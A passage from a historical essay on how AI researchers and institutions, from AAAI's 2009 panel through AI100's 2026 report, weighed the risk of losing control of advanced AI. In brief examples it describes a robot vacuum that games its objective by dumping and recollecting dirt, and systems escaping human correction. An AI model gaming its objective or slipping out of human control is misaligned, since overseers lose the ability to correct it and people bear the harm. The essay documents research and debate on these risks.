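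He also doubted that AGI would be very profitable, since he saw little economic reason to automate what people already did well. Yet he said most AI researchers believed AGI was possible. He wanted more research on safety, with help from law, philosophy and economics. He compared AI researchers to the developers of jet propulsion, who may not have been well placed to foresee whether it would be used in bombers or record-breaking cars. If he was right, a survey of AI researchers is a poor guide to how AI will affect society, and so was the panel, since almost all its members were computer scientists. Dietterich remembered the panel as interesting but said it "did not produce many concrete results".

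### Russell on the field's neglect

Of the three interviews, Russell's is the most useful on why so few researchers worked on long-term risk. Some did not take the idea seriously because it had circulated for years in science fiction and among a fringe of the AI community, most of whom lacked strong technical credentials. Others had devoted their careers to the benefits of AI and defensively took talk of danger as an attack by people who feared technology. Working on abstract risks would also take time away from research that was useful now. The field was large and fragmented, with no international body to set guidelines for highly intelligent systems.

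Russell thought the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework for studying the problem. He suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two to create one. He expected it to take a few more years to publish the framework and get useful results, and thought government funders were unlikely to pay for research before the framework existed. A researcher in 2014 could therefore have agreed with Russell about the danger and still have had no obvious experiment to run.

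These explanations account for the researchers' silence but do not show that they were wrong. Russell was also trying to change their minds, as an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. But he had seen the lack of interest himself when he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s. He came away thinking that most people in the field did not want to concentrate on the long-term effects of major advances.

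Russell told GiveWell that the panel's main conclusion had been that such technology was "too far in the future to be of present concern", but the chairs wrote of "low likelihood" and gave no dates. The difference matters because reassurance based on distance should fade as the technology gets closer, which is not necessarily true of reassurance based on improbability. Russell thought the case for delay had weakened over the previous five to ten years, and the panel had met exactly five years earlier.

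He may still have noticed something the chairs left out. Mitchell's estimate of 20 to 40 years is an argument about timing, and Dietterich's view that there was no evidence for a chain reaction is an argument about likelihood, so panelists were using both kinds of argument by 2014, though the two men may have argued differently in 2009. McAllester expected a chain reaction, so three of the 25 panelists had given three different answers.

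The most-cited authors' answers are harder to reconcile with what AAAI's interim report called "the overall comfort of scientists". It would be strange to feel comfortable about an 8% chance of existential catastrophe, even if a person might reasonably call it low. The estimate assumes that HLMI exists, but that condition removes little of the risk, since the same group's median date for a 90% chance of HLMI was 2070. The chairs may still have described their 25 colleagues accurately. Müller and Bostrom asked different people four years later, and they asked for a number, which forces respondents to consider an outcome they might have dismissed in conversation.

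### Later surveys

Much larger surveys have since produced similar numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, including AAAI and IJCAI. The survey defined HLMI more strictly, as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast still gave it a 50% chance by 2047. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9%, almost the same as among the 29 authors a decade earlier, and the median was 5%.

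The researchers were more open to an intelligence explosion than the panel had been. Grace and colleagues described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Russell had described a problem in which an advanced AI delivers exactly what people ask for and not what they want. Just over half of the researchers rated this problem as very important or among the most important in the field. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, a view fairly close to the panel's in 2009.

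Dietterich was invited to take part but refused after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and objected that some required him to assume HLMI would be built. About 15% of those invited took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that the invitation did not mention risk and that people who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the result, though it does not show what Dietterich and others who refused would have said.

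A different question produced much less alarming answers. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed replies from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, about 4% of those invited. Asked to name the one thing that worried them most about AI, only 3% gave an existential risk, and another 4% mentioned alignment or control. Malicious use came first, at 11%. The two surveys do not contradict each other, because someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still worry more about criminals, as Mitchell did.

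Researchers' views on what to do may have moved further. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of respondents to a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Müller and Bostrom did not ask their respondents about this.

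## What the field's institutions did, from the 2009 briefing to AI100

The panelists presented their work to other AI researchers on 15 July 2009, in a one-hour session at the IJCAI conference in Pasadena, California. Horvitz and Selman moderated. IJCAI listed six speakers: Dietterich, Mitchell, Tambe, Waltz, David Parkes of Harvard University and Edwina Rissland of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Tambe and Waltz had each led a focus group. The list did not include McAllester, who had led the group on control and was the one panelist known to expect an AI chain reaction. He may have been left off for an ordinary reason, such as travel.

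In August the chairs promised a final report, but *Singularity Hypotheses* could reprint only the interim version in 2012. As of 2026, AAAI's page on the panel lists no final report, though it still gives an email address for comments on the study.

In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, his memo on the panel's successor, Horvitz (2014) wrote that many of the topics the panel discussed "would not be easy to address in a single setting" and that he had come to want a long-term programme of study. He did not say what had happened to the panel's final report, but he may have lost interest in finishing it once he had a larger project in mind.

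### Between the panel and 2014

Over the next five years, students could still read about long-term risk in the field's standard textbook, Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The third edition came out within a year of the Asilomar meeting. Its section on the ethics and risks of developing AI included the end of the human race among the possible results of success, and discussed Good's ultraintelligent machine and Yudkowsky's friendly AI. The section was in the second-to-last chapter, after about a thousand pages on how to build AI, so many courses probably never reached it.

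In August 2013 Russell also organised and chaired a panel in Beijing at IJCAI, the field's main international conference, called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" One of the speakers was Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath, who had helped to write a set of principles of robotics for a British research council. *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013) lists the others as Henry Kautz, a recent president of AAAI, Sebastian Thrun, who had been on Horvitz's panel, and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg's invitation was a change from the 2009 panel, which had included nobody from the groups most worried about superintelligence.

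The speakers argued about whether humanity ever faces existential threats. Bryson accepted that people predict an apocalypse much more often than mass destruction happens, but pointed out that whole cultures, languages and species have disappeared. One of the optimists, whom she did not name, replied that such disasters had only ever destroyed a group, not everyone. "Groups are getting bigger," Bryson answered. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks extinction is impossible, but it gives no particular reason to expect AI to cause it.

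An audience member asked what the speakers recommended. As Bryson remembered it, Russell wanted AI researchers to get organised, as the scientists who worked on biological weapons had done, and to do better than the physicists. Bryson proposed that designers not make human-like machines sensitive to social status, so that the machines would neither suffer from being subordinate nor want to dominate. Thrun was "extremely optimistic" and perhaps just wanted people not to be afraid.

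The session took place on a Friday afternoon, after the last contributed talk, and several speakers worried that everyone would have gone to see Beijing. But the hall was full, more so than for many plenary sessions, and Bryson concluded that people at IJCAI cared about the topic. Her account is one speaker's memory, and people may have come out of curiosity, but the attendance is hard to reconcile with the idea that mainstream researchers had no interest in the subject before *Superintelligence* appeared.

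However, neither the textbook section nor the conference panel required anyone to fund research on long-term risk or to change what they worked on.

### A study for a hundred years

In early 2014, Horvitz proposed to colleagues at Stanford a hundred-year programme to study AI's effects on people and society. He had decided a university would be the most stable host, and he chose Stanford partly for its strength in law, ethics, psychology, medicine and neuroscience as well as AI. The university accepted in June and announced AI100 in December.

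A standing committee with rotating membership oversees AI100, and a Stanford professor is faculty director. Every five years the committee recruits a study panel, which spends about a year assessing how AI has advanced and how it has affected society, then publishes a report with recommendations. The committee may set terms of reference for the panel and can commission special studies between reports. Horvitz also wanted Stanford to keep a public archive of reports, deliberations and related material.

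This design would fix several of the 2009 panel's weaknesses. AAAI's study had depended on a president whose term was ending, and nobody had a lasting duty to make sure a final report appeared. A series of reports also lets later panels check earlier predictions, and Horvitz listed the field's record of predicting its own advances among the topics to study. The leadership changed less than the structure, since four of the seven members of the first standing committee, Horvitz, Grosz, Mitchell and Mackworth, had served on the AAAI panel.

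Horvitz's memo set out 18 topics as a sample of what AI100 might cover. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Topics |
|---|---|
| Progress and benefits | Technical trends and surprises; key opportunities; delays in putting advances to use |
| Society and government | Privacy; democracy and freedom; law; ethics; economics |
| Weapons and crime | Warfare; criminal uses |
| People and machines | Collaboration; human cognition; psychology; communication with the public |
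| Control | Safety and autonomy; loss of control |
| The mind | Neuroscience; philosophy of mind |

Several of these topics continued the 2009 discussions. The panel had warned about malware that studies its victims, and Horvitz now imagined malware that follows a person across devices and services and experiments on them to improve. On democracy, he worried about systems optimised to change how people vote, perhaps without their noticing. He also stressed the harm of using AI too slowly, writing that patients were dying because hospitals had not widely adopted methods that already worked. He expected such delays and missed opportunities to keep outweighing the concerns some people had voiced about AI.

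Horvitz asked whether an autonomous system could recognise when it did not know enough to act, and turn to people for help. He wanted researchers to combine theorem proving, decision theory and program verification to keep such systems' behaviour within safe limits, and noted that progress would also be relevant to loss of control. The sceptics of 2009 had been able to support this kind of research.

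### Loss of control, in 2009 and 2014

The memo's entry on loss of control left the question much more open than the interim report had. In 2009 the chairs had recorded overall scepticism and advised researchers to tell the public about the "low likelihood" of radical outcomes. In 2014 Horvitz asked, "Are such dystopic outcomes possible?" He also asked what paths might lead to them, what people could do to make them less likely, and what research would help people understand a dangerous superintelligence or an intelligence explosion.

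The interim report had attributed the worry to popular novels and films, whereas in the memo he mentioned science fiction but added that scientists had raised the possibility too. He also distinguished a fast rise to superintelligence from a "slow, insidious course of refinement", which matters because someone who doubts an intelligence explosion could still worry about losing control gradually.

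But some of the change comes from comparing an interim report that summarised findings with a memo that listed questions for other people to answer. Horvitz's brief for the AAAI panel had also been fairly open, and that panel ended up sceptical, so the open questions in 2014 did not guarantee that the people conducting the next study would be open-minded.

Horvitz also continued to treat fear as a problem in itself. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he wrote in the memo, and he suggested that studies could reduce them either by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by guiding efforts to prevent them. Under psychology, he asked what fears of superintelligence were based on and how popular stories contributed to them. Under communication, he asked whether anxiety about losing control, which some considered "premature or erroneous", might slow or shut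 down research that would help humanity. These are reasonable things to study, but he did not also ask whether researchers might be too comfortable.

### Why the subject became prominent

By the time Stanford announced AI100, the risks of advanced AI were in the news. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could be extremely hard to control and that its makers might get only one chance to control it. Elon Musk recommended the book and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In early December, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In January, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) wrote in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that discussions of AI had "jumped into the public eye over the past year" and that several luminaries had spoken of a threat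 to humanity's future.

Horvitz proposed AI100 months before *Superintelligence* came out, and Stanford accepted a month before, so the book cannot have prompted it. The Beijing panel was earlier still. Horvitz traced the idea for AI100 to the AAAI panel. The book and the celebrities who praised it can explain why the public and the press took notice, and why researchers felt they had to respond, but some of the field's own activity had begun before the book came out.

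In slides from January 2015, Selman reported a change in sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers over the previous five years. He thought the main cause was that machine perception was finally starting to work, so researchers could connect their older work on planning and reasoning to the world. He gave the example of RoboBrain, a project to build a shared store of knowledge for robots in places such as homes. A robot could learn from video to recognise what people were doing, anticipate what they would do next, and plan sequences of hundreds of actions.

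Selman's other causes included deep learning, IBM's engineering work on Watson, and commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu "at a scale never seen before in our field". He did not list *Superintelligence* or the public warnings. He also saw important gaps, such as common sense. A person who reads that a large ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam" knows at once that "it" means the table, and Selman wasn't sure that machines could learn to work this out.

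Selman's explanation fits what happened before July 2014 better than one based on the book does, and as co-chair of the 2009 panel he could compare the mood then and later. But it is an impression unsupported by numbers, and it explains a change of mind about the pace of AI better than a change of mind about danger. A researcher could decide that human-level AI was approaching and welcome it. Selman said there was still no consensus on what to do. Bostrom and others supplied arguments for why faster progress might be dangerous, and progress in the laboratory made it harder to put off considering them. On this evidence, technical progress probably did more to change researchers' expectations, while the public warnings did more to get them to discuss the risks openly.

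### The open letter

In January 2015 AI researchers and others published an open letter calling for work to make AI robust and beneficial. It eventually collected more than 8,000 signatures. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the research agenda behind the letter, drew on a conference held that same January. Russell wrote it with Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They named the AAAI panel as one of several earlier efforts and described their document as "a natural continuation" of that work.

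Less than a year earlier, Russell had told GiveWell that the field lacked a technical framework for studying the problem. The agenda was a first attempt at one, and divided the technical work into four parts:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets those requirements doesn't also do something unwanted.
- Security means stopping outsiders from manipulating the system.
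- Control means keeping people able to correct the system after it has started to operate.

An example from Russell and Norvig's textbook shows why verification isn't enough. Suppose that a robot vacuum cleaner's only requirement is to collect the most dirt it can. If it is able to empty its own container, it will keep tipping the dirt onto the floor and collecting it again. Proving that the robot meets its requirement wouldn't reveal the problem, because the mistake is in the requirement. Russell and colleagues also described an obstacle for machines that improve themselves. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, establish the reliability of another system much like itself, which makes it difficult for each version of a machine to prove its successor safe before handing over to it.

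They argued that long-term research was justified even if superintelligence was unlikely and its timing unknown. They wrote that the probability of AI surpassing people at most cognitive tasks in the foreseeable future need only be "non-negligible", just as people insure their homes against fires they don't expect. They added that experts are bad at ruling things out. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

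The Rutherford story is a little unfair as evidence, since AI's history has at least as many predictions that were too optimistic. The insurance argument is stronger, although it assumes that the research would reduce the risk. By that argument, someone who agreed with the 2009 panel that an intelligence explosion was unlikely could still sign the letter, which helps explain how it gathered so much support. For the same reason, the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many people were worried.

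### A rationale at last

Dietterich, who was president of AAAI in 2015, and Horvitz had both been on the panel. That October they published a longer article, *Rise of Concerns about AI*, in the magazine of the main American computing society. They gave a technical reason for doubting an intelligence explosion, writing that it "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning.

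Computational complexity is the study of how quickly the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. In many planning problems, each extra step can double the number of possibilities to search. A computer a thousand times faster could then plan only about ten steps further ahead, because doubling ten times multiplies the work by 1,024. A machine that kept improving itself might therefore make smaller and smaller gains for the same effort.

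This argument is better than anything in the interim report, but these limits mostly concern exact answers to the hardest cases. People get by with approximations and rules of thumb, and a machine could find much better ones without breaking any known limit. The limits therefore make endless acceleration implausible, but they don't show that progress would stop near human ability. Dietterich and Horvitz admitted that nobody had explored the possibility deeply in formal work, and that self-design might still produce "significant jumps in competencies".

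They urged computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control, even if the risks seemed "very small and far in the future". But they thought it more important for the field to concentrate on five nearer risks: bugs, cyberattacks, machines that follow instructions too literally, awkward transfers of control between people and machines, and effects on jobs and inequality. They called following instructions too literally the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem. For example, a passenger who tells a driverless car to get to the airport as quickly as possible does not want it to drive at 125 miles per hour. They noted that many stories of superintelligence out of control are versions of this problem, so their list of nearer risks already included a good part of the longer-term one.

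They were also more worried about control than their doubts about superintelligence might suggest. A system with access to financial markets, weapons or machines that make biological molecules could be dangerous without being especially intelligent, and they wanted research on "even temporary losses of control". The priorities were still roughly those of 2009, but the commitment had changed from explaining why scientists were comfortable, as the panel had promised, to finding out whether that comfort was justified.

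### Later panels

AI100's first study panel, which Stone chaired, reported in 2016. It focused on how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030 and found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humanity. As in 2009, this finding was reassurance about the near future more than an answer to the long-term question. The second panel, in 2021, described pressing dangers already present, such as disinformation and discrimination in medicine.

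AAAI also returned to the subject with a new presidential panel. In March 2025 it published a report on the future of AI research, led by its president, Francesca Rossi. One of the report's 17 topics was artificial general intelligence. Members of the team later held a series of video discussions on selected chapters, starting with that one. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) announced the recording that December. Rossi moderated, and the speakers were Horvitz, Russell and Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen University. Horvitz had also discussed AI's long-term future for AAAI at Asilomar in 2009, and Russell was a prominent advocate of work on the control problem.

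AI100 published its third report on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel of 12, which included Norvig (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The panel wrote that the approach behind recent progress, which uses ever more data and computing power, was already running into limits, and that AI was "not yet paying its way". But it was less reassuring about risk than its predecessors. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, one of its 12 main conclusions was that risks once dismissed as "pure science fiction" were starting to appear, and that older ethical worries needed more attention than ever. Another was that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be in 2026.
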